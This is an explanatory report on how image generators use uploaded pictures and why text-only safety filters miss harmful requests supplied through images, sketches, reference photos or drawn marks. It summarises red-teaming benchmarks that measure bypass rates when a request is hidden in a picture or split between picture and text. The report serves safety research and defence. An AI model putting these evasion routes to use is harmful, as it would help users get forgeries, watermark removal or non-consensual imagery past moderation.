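# User-Supplied Images as a Way Around the Safety Filters of Image Generators

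## How image generators take pictures as input, and where safety filters sit

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures on request. In the first large public products, the request was a typed sentence, called the prompt. Current products also accept pictures, such as a photograph to alter, a rough sketch to finish, or a portrait whose face should reappear in another scene. Image-conditioned generation means producing a picture from an input picture, with or without text, and is now an everyday activity. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, a count that includes both edits and pictures made from text alone.

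Companies add safety filters to image generators to block sexual pictures of real people, child abuse imagery, extremist propaganda and other material their rules forbid. Many of these filters are designed to check text, so a user can get a request past them by uploading a picture that conveys what they would have caught in writing. How often this works and which defences help depend on how the generator takes in the picture and where the filters sit.

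### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, software adds random noise to ordinary pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only static remains, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure static and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts until a clean picture is left. Many models do all this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, first shrinks a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64.

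Without a prompt, this procedure produces a random plausible picture. To guide it with text, a second network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which the denoising network uses at every round. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's effect by making one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and moving the result further in the direction the prompt shifted it. The numbers that guide the procedure can also come from a picture instead of text.

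Newer multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data at once, cut both words and pictures into small units called tokens and place them in a single sequence. An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, much as a chatbot writes a reply word by word. OpenAI moved to this design in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the older DALL·E generators, which were diffusion models, with the new one, an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT that can take one or several pictures and transform them.

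Some models combine the two designs. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) sorts models that both interpret and generate pictures into diffusion, autoregressive and hybrid families. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses a close relative of diffusion but works on a joint sequence, in which the tokens of the uploaded picture are appended to those of the picture in progress. Both sets of tokens interact with the tokens of the instruction. If the user uploads nothing, the same network makes a picture from the text alone.

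### Five ways in

The oldest of the five routes is **image-to-image**, in which the user supplies a whole picture as a starting point, such as a few stripes of blue and green paint for a lake and its shore. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, showed that an ordinary diffusion model can turn such a painting into something like a photograph with no extra training. The program adds enough noise to hide the brushwork but keep the layout, then denoises as usual. More noise makes the result more realistic but less like the user's painting.

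In **inpainting**, the user marks a region of a picture and the model repaints only that region, based on what surrounds it. A typical use is removing a litter bin from a beach photograph. The method is appealing because the rest of the photograph stays unchanged.

**Structural guides** fix an image's composition but leave its content open. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced the best-known tool, ControlNet, which is built on Stable Diffusion. The guide may be a line drawing, a map of distances from the camera, or a stick figure that records a pose. A user could take the pose from a snapshot of a friend, type "chef in kitchen", and get a chef standing in that pose. ControlNet freezes the original model and trains a copy of part of it to process the guide and feed the result into the original. Zhang and colleagues blanked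 out half of the prompts during training so that the network would learn to recognise content from the guide itself, and as a result the tool works even without a text prompt.

A **reference image** shows the model something to reproduce, such as a character, a product or a painting style, and the text prompt describes the new setting. Batifol and colleagues start with an image of a cartoon bird and place it in a cinema and later in a grocery shop, where it is still recognisably the same bird. Their model can do this from a single upload, without the extra training on several pictures of the subject that earlier methods needed.

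The last route, **instruction-based editing**, is the one most people now encounter. The user uploads a photograph and types a command such as "make it afternoon". The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) credits the first model trained to follow such commands to Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*. They had no large collection of edits to train on, so they made one. They wrote 700 examples by hand, used these to train the language model GPT-3 to generate more than 450,000 others, and used Stable Diffusion to generate the "before" and "after" pictures. Their model has two settings, one for how closely the result matches the uploaded picture and one for how closely it follows the command.

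This route differs from others in requiring very little writing from the user. Someone who wants to remove a hat from a photograph can type "Remove the hat" without describing the puppy wearing it, the sofa or the room, because the photograph already shows them. For *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a blog post about the OpenAI release of that name, Willison (2026) uploaded a line chart and asked for a raccoon scientist studying it thoughtfully, without indicating what the chart plotted. He got back the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat in front of it.

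Products rarely keep the five apart. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised sketches, reference photographs and precise edits as features of one tool, and the user sees little more than an upload button and a text box. Batifol and colleagues gathered 1,026 pairs of pictures and requests from real use cases to test their model. About two thirds were plain editing instructions and a quarter were references. A curated test set is a loose guide to what the public does, though its mix fits the way companies now market these tools.

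### One request, and the points where a check can sit

When someone uploads a photograph of their kitchen and types "paint the cupboards green", the request goes to an editing system. "System" here means the deployed product, which includes the model and the filters and interface around it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same sense in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. The distinction between system and model matters because two companies can offer the same model behind very different filters.

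A text filter checks only the four words the user typed. It may be a list of forbidden terms or a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into allowed and disallowed. Either kind allows a request for green cupboards.

An input-image check examines only the uploaded picture. One kind compares it with a database of pictures already identified as illegal. OpenAI does this with Safer, a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn. Another kind estimates what a picture contains when it isn't in the database. When OpenAI launched image editing in ChatGPT in March 2025, it did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children, so it built a classifier to predict whether an upload showed a child, an adult or nobody. A photograph of an empty kitchen would pass both kinds of check.

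The two checks described so far work separately, so they miss some harms. A photograph of a receipt and the instruction "change the date" are each harmless alone, but together they may amount to a request for a forgery. This is edit-dependent harm, which lies in the change from the input picture to the output. Catching it takes conditioning-aware moderation, which reads all the inputs together and judges the edit the user is requesting. In the kitchen example, such a check only has to recognise that the user wants to see a new colour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists a combined analysis of pictures and prompts among the company's safety layers.

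The model itself can also refuse a request. In ChatGPT this happens early, because the chat model reads the conversation first and decides whether to call the image tool. Developers can also build refusals into the image model's weights, the numbers set during training. Batifol and colleagues trained their model to avoid generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. A model trained this way may return a tamer picture than the user wanted, without any refusal message.

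If nothing has stopped the request, the model edits the photograph to show the cupboards painted. An output classifier then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Its advantage over earlier filters is that it examines the picture itself, without having to predict the result from a sentence and a photograph. But by then the company has already paid to generate the picture.

Finally, the system may attach a provenance mark. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin in an industry-standard format, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks let someone who later comes across the green kitchen image find out that software made it, but they don't block anything.

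Few systems run all of these checks, and the order varies. A person who downloads a model and runs it at home may have no checks beyond what is built into the model's weights. Alibaba offers its Qwen image editor both as a download and as a paid online service, so Yang and colleagues could compare the two. They sent both versions the same 5,940 requests, a mix of harmful and harmless. The downloaded model refused none of them. The online service, built on the same model, blocked 6.8 per cent, so the filtering came from the service around the model.

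### Why the first filters read words

OpenAI's early safeguards for DALL·E 2 focused mainly on text. The company opened a preview of the model to a small group in April 2022. A month later, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made 3 million images and that OpenAI had improved its text filters in response to what it was learning. DALL·E 2 could already make variations of an image and repaint parts of it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* mentions upload filters among the safeguards of that period.

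OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) describes the next version as a system that takes a text prompt and generates a new image. The first safeguards it lists outside the model are ChatGPT's refusals to write certain prompts and classifiers that check the prompt. This was sensible engineering for such a product, because the prompt contained the user's whole request, and a check on it could refuse the request before the model started generating an image.

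Uploads then became a central feature. In March 2025, OpenAI listed image-to-image transformation first among the new capabilities that it thought brought new risks, and by then its blocking stage used image classifiers as well as text classifiers. The shift has been uneven across the industry. Yang and colleagues still judged in 2026 that safety mechanisms on commercial platforms work mainly on text, and they suspect this is because the mechanisms evolved from filters built for one kind of input. They infer this from how the systems behave, since outsiders cannot inspect the filters, so their explanation is plausible but remains a guess.

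### Four ways to count

Tests of these filters report several percentages that measure different things and are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical test, researchers send an editing system 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

The early checks refuse 50 of the harmful requests, and the model makes a picture for each of the other 50. Twenty of these pictures are innocuous because they don't match the request or show a milder version of it, and the other 30 break the rules. The output classifier blocks 20 of those 30, so the researchers receive 30 pictures, 10 of which break the rules. On inspection, 6 of the 10 are seriously harmful and clear enough to count as a valid result. The system also blocks 8 of the 100 harmless requests.

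| Measure | Definition | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Share of harmful requests that the system does not refuse | 30 of 100, or 30% |
| High-risk ratio | Share of harmful requests that yield a valid and seriously harmful picture | 6 of 100, or 6% |
| Recall (of the output classifier) | Share of truly violating cases that the filter catches | 20 of 30, or 67% |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the system blocks | 8 of 100, or 8% |

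Many papers call the bypass rate the "attack success rate", which makes it sound worse than it is. Here 30 requests got through, but only 6 did serious damage. Yang and colleagues record whether a system allowed a request, and they point out that an allowed request may still produce a safe picture. Readers cannot calculate a high-risk ratio from a study that reports only whether requests were allowed.

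Recall needs the most care because it depends on which violating pictures are counted. The 67 per cent above is the recall of one filter, measured only on the violating pictures that reached it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 instead takes pictures that an automated grader judged to be violations and reports the share that either the prompt layer or the image layer would have caught. Both are legitimate uses of the term, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

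Over-refusal should be considered alongside the other three because a system that refuses everything has a bypass rate of zero. In OpenAI's 2025 tests with outside testers' conversations, adding the chat model's refusals to the other filters cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent but raised over-refusal from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent.

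## Why a filter on words misses what a picture supplies

The way image generators work partly explains why text filters fail, and tests can measure how often they do. Each of the five routes gives the generator information that need not appear in the prompt, and the published methods show where that information enters. This evidence proves that a text filter can miss such information, but not how many people take advantage of this or how well a particular company has addressed it.

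### Image-to-image

The method that Meng and colleagues devised for turning a rough painting into a realistic picture starts with one line of arithmetic:

x(t) = α(t) · x(0) + σ(t) · z

Here x(0) is the uploaded picture as a grid of numbers, z is random noise of the same size, and x(t) is the mixture that the model starts denoising. The weights α and σ set how much of the picture and how much noise go into the mixture. In one common version α² + σ² = 1, so adding more noise reduces the picture's share.

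If the picture's values vary as much as the noise does, the picture accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in the mixture (0.8 squared) when the noise is light (α = 0.8, σ = 0.6). When the noise is heavy (α = 0.28, σ = 0.96), it accounts for 8 per cent, and a person looking at the mixture would see little but static.

The layout still survives, because averaging over an area cancels random noise but preserves the colour of a patch. Suppose the painting shows a blue lake beside a green shore, and the two differ by 1 in one colour channel. The heavy dose of noise shrinks that difference to 0.28, which is far too small to notice in a single pixel with noise of 0.96. Averaging over a block of 16 by 16 pixels divides the noise by 16, the square root of the number of pixels, leaving 0.06. The difference between lake and shore stays at 0.28, nearly five times as large. So the model can recover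 the shoreline, although a line one pixel wide is probably lost. With the light dose, even a patch of 2 by 2 pixels stands out, with a difference of 0.8 against noise of 0.3.

For a version of the method that adds noise without fading the picture, Meng and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the result can be from the upload. With high probability, the squared distance between the two is at most σ² times a factor that grows with σ². Adding less noise therefore lowers this limit, whatever the picture shows.

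The upload doesn't need much detail, either. One experiment used simulated paintings of churches with 3 to 50 colours. The generated pictures stayed about equally close to the paintings, at a distance of 36.0 with 3 colours and 37.4 with 50, though those made from three-colour paintings were less realistic.

The models had learned from unlabelled pictures and took no text, so the painting was the whole request. Today's products usually add a text box, but the words only have to supply what the picture lacks. If someone uploads the painting of the lake and types "realistic photograph", the text filter receives only two words, neither of which mentions water.

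### Inpainting

Inpainting preserves much more of the upload. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, showed how to do it with an ordinary diffusion model that had never practised the task. The user's selection becomes a mask m, a grid with 1 for each pixel to repaint and 0 for each pixel to keep. After every round of denoising, the program assembles the picture from two sources:

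x(t) = m · g(t) + (1 − m) · u(t)

The term g(t) is what the model has generated so far, and u(t) is the user's upload with a matching amount of noise, mixed by the same formula as in image-to-image. At each round, the program overwrites whatever the model did outside the mask with the original. The noise in u(t) shrinks to nothing by the end, so the known region comes back exactly, as *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) points out. That paper applies the formula to dead regions in a particle detector, which suggests that the method depends little on what the picture shows.

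The kept pixels also influence the new ones, because the model denoises the assembled picture as a whole. In the simplest version, this influence was shallow. In one example from Lugmayr and colleagues, the model filled a gap in a photograph of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of the dog. They made the new region fit its surroundings better by repeatedly adding some noise back and denoising again.

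Their method also used no text. A user who marks the litter bin in a beach photograph can leave the prompt blank, because the sand around it is enough to suggest more sand. Everything outside the mask gets past a text filter, including the place, any writing and the faces of anyone present. The mask adds the location of the change. Other inpainting models learn the task in training and may not follow this formula, but they also work from a picture and a marked region.

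### Structural guides

A line drawing or a stick figure contains far less than a photograph, so it might seem that the prompt must still do most of the work. The design of ControlNet shows why that need not be so. For each block of the network that it modifies, Zhang and colleagues compute

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′))

F(x; Θ) is the original block, with its weights Θ frozen. The rest adds a copy of the block, with trainable weights Θ′, that receives the guide c as well as the usual input x. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights start at zero, so at the start of training the addition equals zero and the model works exactly as before. As these weights move away from zero, the guide begins to influence the picture.

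The copy starts with what the original learned from billions of pictures, including what houses, animals and kitchens look like. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by pairing a sketch with no prompt, a vague prompt about image quality, a prompt that contradicted the sketch, and an accurate prompt such as "a nice house". ControlNet succeeded in all four cases. A smaller variant, with a single layer in place of each copied block, failed when the prompt was missing or vague. The full version could evidently identify what the sketch depicted, so the sketch supplied the subject as well as the composition. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with small batches of pictures and report no success rate, so the test proves that a guide image can replace the prompt but doesn't establish how reliably it does so.

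Guide images are popular partly because some things are hard to describe in words. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the exact position of a human body as an example. A yoga teacher who wants an illustration of a particular posture would struggle to describe every joint, but she can supply a stick figure instead. The posture then reaches the model without passing through the text filter.

General-purpose editors also accept such guides. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025) gave OpenAI's model sketches, outlines, depth maps and pose skeletons. The model produced plausible pictures from the sketches but often departed from their exact lines. A picture that follows a sketch only loosely still keeps the gist of it.

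There is little research on the safety of this route. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) mentions only in passing that people can use add-ons such as ControlNet to restore unsafe generation in a model. Searches of the research literature found no study dedicated to red-teaming structural guides, which means deliberately trying to get past safeguards with them. The formula and the blank-prompt results show that a guide can carry content around a text filter, but the searches found no measurement of how often this defeats the filters on a real product.

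### Reference images

To see how a reference image gets in, it helps to know how the prompt does. Stable Diffusion uses a step called cross-attention. Each patch of the picture in progress has a list of numbers called a query, and each piece of the prompt has two lists, a key and a value. The program compares a patch's query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and blends the values in those proportions. A patch that is turning into sky might draw mostly on the word "blue". In symbols,

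Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, softmax is the conversion into weights, and dividing by √d, with d the length of a key, keeps the numbers in a workable range.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, added a parallel step for pictures:

output = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

K and V still come from the prompt, while K′ and V′ come from the reference image. An image-recognition network called CLIP and a small trained layer first condense that image into four lists of numbers. The weight λ sets how strongly the image counts, and setting it to zero restores the original text-only model. A text filter checks only the prompt, so it cannot detect what the image adds to the same sum.

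The adapter runs with an empty prompt. Ye and colleagues took 5,000 captioned photographs, generated four pictures from each, and scored how well the results matched the captions. The adapter scored 0.588, close to the 0.608 of the best model trained from scratch to accept pictures, while earlier adapters scored between 0.421 and 0.506. These scores have no everyday unit, so they are more useful for comparing models than on their own. The photographs evidently supplied much of the information that captions would have.

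In 2023, the adapter could turn a reference photograph of a ginger cat into a similar cat in a similar style, but not reliably the same cat, which Ye and colleagues listed as its main weakness. The image editor in Google's Gemini app can now keep a person or pet consistent across edits and blend several photographs, according to Google's post *10 examples of Nano Banana* (Breuer, 2025). A user can therefore supply someone's identity without typing a name, so a text filter that looks for the names of public figures has nothing to match.

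### Marks that act as instructions

Instruction-based editing seems to be the route on which a text filter should do best, because the user writes down what to change. But editors that interpret pictures can also take the instruction from the picture. With the system of Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VibeEdit*, a user circles a chair and writes a new colour next to it, scribbles over an object to remove it, or draws an arrow to move it. Their formula for the edited picture is simply

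output = f(I, C)

where I is the source picture and C is the layer of marks. It has no term for a prompt, so a text filter would receive nothing.

The model's vision-language encoder, a network that interprets words and pictures together, extracts the request from the marked-up picture. The part that generates the new picture gets the clean original and the marks as separate layers, so it can follow the marks without copying them into the result. To train the system, Zhao and colleagues built 1.55 million pairs of before-and-after pictures and drew marks on them in varied strokes and handwriting.

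They did this for a practical reason. When a room has six chairs, pointing at one and saying "make that chair red" is easier than describing in writing which chair to change. On 419 test cases that emphasised scenes with similar objects, their system scored 79.9 on a scale that rates both the edit and how well it preserves the rest of the image. The best rival scored 67.4, even though it received a detailed written instruction for each case. This suggests that companies will want to support pointing.

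Some image generators already follow marks drawn on a picture. In December 2025, Google announced that Gemini users could circle, draw or write on a picture to show where they wanted changes, and Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that adding a text prompt was optional. *Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* (2026) reports models' scores on an existing benchmark for following drawn marks. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 on single edits and 75.5 on three edits at once. The open version of Alibaba's Qwen editor rose from 28.6 to 63.3 on single edits between two releases. According to Zhao and colleagues, that benchmark also supplies written task instructions, so the scores don't measure how well models follow marks alone. Part of another benchmark, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), puts the instruction in annotations on the picture instead of in the prompt.

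A company can fix part of this problem by extracting handwritten notes from the uploaded image and passing them to the text filter. This helps with a note that says "blue" but not with an arrow, which has no words to extract.

### One wording, one verdict

These mechanisms support a general argument about any filter that receives only text:

1. A text filter gives one verdict for each wording, whatever picture comes with it.
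2. For some wordings, the edit is harmless with one picture and harmful with another.
3. So for each of those wordings, the filter gives the wrong verdict on at least one of the pictures.

A filter on words, by definition, checks only words. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes the common design as a function F(p), where p is the prompt. The software converts the prompt to numbers, measures how far it lies from each entry on a list of unsafe prompts, and discards it if any distance falls below a threshold. The calculation does not use the picture. A more sophisticated text classifier would judge meaning better, but its only input would still be the prompt.

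Whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the picture. "Remove the text in the corner" is harmless when the text is a date that the user's own camera stamped on a holiday photograph. If the text is a photo agency's watermark and the user hasn't paid for the picture, the user is asking for help with copyright infringement. Yang and colleagues give the example of a request to improve the quality of a violent photograph, which they say no one can judge from the instruction alone. Their benchmark applies the same nine instructions to 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures, so any difference in how a system treats the two groups must come from the pictures. With neutral instructions, the Google and OpenAI systems refused fewer than a quarter of the requests on unsafe pictures.

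This argument does not apply to text filters on generators that accept only text, since users cannot upload a picture that changes the meaning of the prompt. It also does not apply to wordings that are unacceptable with any picture, which a text filter can block without blocking acceptable requests.

Better training cannot help a text filter tell harmful requests from harmless ones when their wording is identical. Suppose 1,000 people type "remove the text in the corner", and 50 of them want to strip a watermark. A filter that allows the wording misses 50 harmful requests, and one that refuses it blocks 950 harmless ones. If q is the share of harmful requests among those with a given wording, the lowest error rate that any text filter can reach on that wording is the smaller of q and 1 − q, or 5 per cent here. A company would be right to allow the wording unless it considered missing a watermark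 removal more than 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless request (950 divided by 50).

The empty prompt is the extreme case. Several of the methods above can work without any words, and a text filter cannot distinguish one wordless request from another. It can only allow them all or refuse them all, and refusing them all would mean users could no longer generate from an image alone.

Software can caption the uploaded image and pass the caption to the text filter. This can help, but only because the filter then receives some information from the picture, and the caption may omit the detail that matters. For example, "A sunset over a harbour" may accurately describe a photograph but leave out the small agency mark in its corner.

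### Checking the words and the picture separately

Adding a check on input images still lets some harmful combinations of text and image through if it works separately from the text filter.

A plumber with an unsent draft of a quote and another user with a shop receipt might each want to straighten the page or change the total.

| Instruction | Plumber's unsent quote | Shop receipt |
|---|---|---|
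| "Straighten the page" | Harmless | Harmless |
| "Change the total to 84" | Harmless | Possible forgery |

The text filter must allow "Change the total to 84" for the plumber to correct his quote, and the input-image check must allow a receipt for the other user to straighten hers. The forgery combines that instruction with a picture of a receipt, so it passes both checks. To stop it, the system would have to reject either the plumber's request or every uploaded receipt.

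A subtler design scores the risk of the instruction and the picture separately and refuses when the sum exceeds a limit. This can handle the receipt, because changing a total and supplying a receipt are each slightly suspicious and together might exceed the limit. But it fails in other cases, however good the scores are. Suppose a user's photograph A has her own caption on the left and an agency's watermark on the right, and her photograph B has them the other way round. "Remove the text on the left" is harmless for A and harmful for B, and the opposite is true of "Remove the text on the right".

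The two harmless requests use each instruction once and each photograph once, and so do the two harmful ones, so the two pairs must have the same total score. But to get all four verdicts right, the harmless pair would have to total at most twice the limit and the harmful pair more than that, which is impossible. The check has to connect "left" with what is on the left of the photograph. An input-image check could solve the problem by reporting "watermark, right-hand side" to another program that compared the report with the instruction, but the combination would be conditioning-aware moderation.

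All these examples involve edit-dependent harm, an idea from *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's examples are deliberate attacks, but the harm has the same structure when nobody is trying to deceive a filter. The person with the receipt, for example, typed exactly what he wants and uploaded the image he wants changed.

An edit can cause harm by removing something that protected someone, such as a watermark or a "sample" stamp, by altering a fact in a document that other people will rely on, or by changing how a real person appears. In each case, a reviewer would want to see the picture before and after the edit and know which change the user asked for.

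### What an output classifier can and cannot settle

An output classifier addresses these problems well for many harms. It checks the finished picture, so it can detect gore or an extremist emblem whether the content came from a prompt, a sketch or a reference photograph. The accuracy of such classifiers has to be tested, but nothing in the design of image-conditioned generation prevents them from working on harms visible in the output.

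Edit-dependent harms are different because the finished picture may be entirely ordinary.

| Edit | What the classifier receives | What it would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an agency's watermark | A clean photograph | That the original had a mark, and whether the user has a licence |
| Changing the total on a receipt | A normal receipt | The original total, and what the user will do with the new version |
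| Making a colleague look 30 years older | A realistic portrait | Whose face it is, and whether he agreed |

The one-verdict argument also applies to a classifier that checks the finished picture. A photograph that never had a watermark can look the same as one whose watermark has just been removed, so the classifier must treat them alike. Better editors make the match closer, because good inpainting leaves a background that looks as if nothing had ever covered it. Forensic software can sometimes detect that a picture has been edited, but that does not help here, because every picture from an editing system has been edited, including the harmless ones.

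The same limitation affects research on editing quality. Zhao and colleagues train their editor with an automatic judge that decides whether each edit succeeded. The judge receives the source picture, the result, matching close-ups of the edited region before and after, and a description of the intended change. It needs all of these even to tell whether an object is gone or whether anything else has changed. A judge checking whether someone has tampered with a receipt would also need the original picture, just as this one does for harmless furniture edits.

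Identity is a partial exception, because a classifier could compare faces in the finished picture with a list of well-known politicians and actors. No suitable list exists for private individuals, and a company that compiled one would create a serious privacy problem. A realistic face is also weak evidence that the person exists, because generators produce convincing faces of invented people.

Giving the check all the inputs fills some of the blanks in the table. It adds the original watermark, the original total, and the fact that the portrait began as an uploaded photograph, but not the licence, the purpose or the consent. Suppose a man uploads his own portrait and asks to look 30 years older, and a colleague who dislikes him uploads the same file with the same request. The man has agreed to only one of these edits, but the instruction, input and output can be identical. A check that uses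 only those three things cannot tell the edits apart, however capable its model is.

Companies have to handle the remaining cases with rules about whole classes of request, or with evidence from outside the picture, such as proof that the user is the person shown. OpenAI's early ban on editing realistic pictures of children, one such rule, meant that the system didn't have to determine who had permission to alter a child's photograph, but it also stopped parents from brightening a birthday picture.

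## Controlled tests of commercial image editors

Researchers can tell from a text filter's design what it must miss, but they need tests to measure how often a particular product misses it. They send the same requests to several image editors and record which requests produce edited pictures. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the picture, the wording, or where the request appears.

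### Ordinary instructions on unsafe pictures

The simplest of these tests involves no deception. Yang and colleagues built EditSafetyBench, a benchmark (a fixed, reusable set of test cases), from 660 pictures in 11 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and spam. The pictures came from an older collection that labeled them safe or unsafe. To avoid borderline cases, they scored each picture with OpenAI's moderation tool and kept the lowest-scoring safe pictures and the highest-scoring unsafe ones, 30 of each per category.

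Each picture comes with nine instructions. Three are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three are protective, such as blurring private details, and three are explicit requests for something harmful.

Besides the downloadable Qwen model, the researchers tested three online systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen editor. The table gives the percentage of requests that each online system blocked.

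| Instruction | Picture | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Protective | Safe | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Protective | Unsafe | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Openly harmful | Safe | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Openly harmful | Unsafe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

Google's system blocked 87.1 per cent of openly harmful instructions across safe and unsafe pictures, and OpenAI's blocked 81.6 per cent. For neutral edits to unsafe pictures, they blocked only 24.2 and 22.4 per cent. An unsafe picture raised the share of blocked requests by about 14 percentage points at Google and 16 at OpenAI when the wording was neutral, but made almost no difference when the wording was harmful. The term "vision-blind" in Yang and colleagues' title is too strong, because both systems responded to the pictures, though much less than to the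 words.

OpenAI's system blocked one of the three harmful instructions every time but let another through in a third of cases, although the moderation tool gave both the same score. The researchers suspect that particular words trigger the filter. The 81.6 per cent is an average over the three instructions, so three others might have given a noticeably different figure.

Alibaba's online editor showed the opposite pattern, blocking about 12 per cent of requests on unsafe pictures and 2 per cent of those on safe ones, almost regardless of the instruction. Yang and colleagues' figures fit a check on the input image much better than their own explanation, basic text filtering. Nearly half of the editor's blocks on unsafe pictures were in the sexual content category.

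Sexual content was an exception at Google and OpenAI too. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's system allowed 60.4 per cent of requests on safe pictures in this category and 14.8 per cent on unsafe ones. Google's allowed 65.2 and 24.4 per cent. For hate, OpenAI's system allowed slightly more requests on unsafe pictures (68.1 per cent) than on safe ones (65.9 per cent). The researchers' explanation is that companies have used detectors for sexual pictures for more than a decade, while judging whether content is hateful or political depends more on context. If so, the weak response to pictures in other categories is due more to a shortage of good detectors than to the design of editing systems.

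### Whether a neutral edit should go through

The low figures for neutral edits are a failure only if the systems should have blocked those edits, which Yang and colleagues admit is debatable. Brightening a violent photograph adds no violence to it, and the photograph already exists. But a sharper copy of a hateful or sexual picture may be more useful to someone who wants to spread it. Yang and colleagues score a refusal as the better answer but accept that the right policy depends on the setting.

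The labels are another reason for doubt, because the 11 categories come from a 2022 OpenAI content policy that counted politicians, ballot boxes and protests as political content, and people who are ill as health content. A request to crop one's own photograph of a demonstration could therefore count as "unsafe". The companies also disagree about political content. OpenAI's policy restricts it and Google's doesn't address it, yet OpenAI's system allowed 70.4 per cent of requests on unsafe political pictures, while Google's allowed 34.8 per cent.

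Protective edits are better evidence, because hardly anyone would want a system to refuse to blur something harmful. On unsafe pictures, Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked about 20 per cent of requests for protective edits, nearly as high a rate as for neutral edits. Conditioning-aware moderation should distinguish between the two kinds of request.

This also affects the over-refusal figures. The paper's headline rates of 14.0 per cent for Google and 11.5 per cent for OpenAI include protective edits to unsafe pictures. On safe pictures alone, the rates work out at 10.9 and 7.0 per cent. As a control, the researchers ran the same instructions on 200 everyday photographs from an unrelated editing dataset, and the rates dropped to 3.6 and 0.7 per cent. The safe pictures in the benchmark share themes with the unsafe ones (a harmless picture in the violence category, for example), which seems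 to have caused some refusals. OpenAI's system also blocked a smaller share of openly harmful instructions on the everyday photographs (68.5 per cent).

The study tested older and smaller models. By October 2026, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) was comparing successors such as GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0. The requests also went through developer interfaces, so ChatGPT's chat model could not refuse them. The four runs cost about $560 in total, so repeating the test on current products would probably be affordable.

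### The same request in words, in a picture, or in both

Two other benchmarks measure what happens when a user tries to hide a request for a harmful picture. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced IESBench, a set of 1,054 pictures in 15 risk categories. Each picture contained the whole request, and the text box stayed empty. The bypass rate was 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 80.9 per cent for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 94.1 per cent for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and 97.5 per cent for Alibaba's online Qwen editor.

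Hou and colleagues submitted a fifth of the cases both as pictures and as text, to check whether the pictures were responsible for those rates or whether weak filters would have let the same requests through in writing. Putting the request in the picture instead of the text raised the bypass rate from 46.8 to 71.7 per cent for GPT Image 1.5 and from 48.8 to 84.4 per cent for Nano Banana Pro. It made almost no difference for Seedream 4.5, because 93.2 per cent of the written requests had already gone through.

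Ye and colleagues added a third condition in their benchmark, SI2ESBench, that split the request between the picture and the text so that neither was complete on its own. They ran all 766 cases in all three conditions, keeping the source photograph, the intended edit and each editor's settings the same. Each cell below gives the bypass rate and then the high-risk ratio, both as percentages of requests.

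| Editor | Text only | Picture only | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 18.0 / 16.0 | 59.5 / 55.1 | 68.3 / 62.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 40.4 / 37.1 | 65.9 / 61.4 | 76.1 / 71.5 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro (Alibaba) | 48.2 / 43.2 | 74.6 / 61.4 | 91.4 / 62.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 55.5 / 50.2 | 80.6 / 73.6 | 92.2 / 74.0 |

Because so little else changed between columns, the results are good evidence that the form of a request affects whether it gets through. Moving the request out of the text caused most of the increase in the high-risk ratio, raising it by 18 to 39 points. Dividing the request raised the ratio by another 7 points for GPT Image 2 and 10 for Nano Banana Pro. For the other two editors, it added less than a point, or about four cases out of 766, even though their bypass rates rose by 17 and 12 points.

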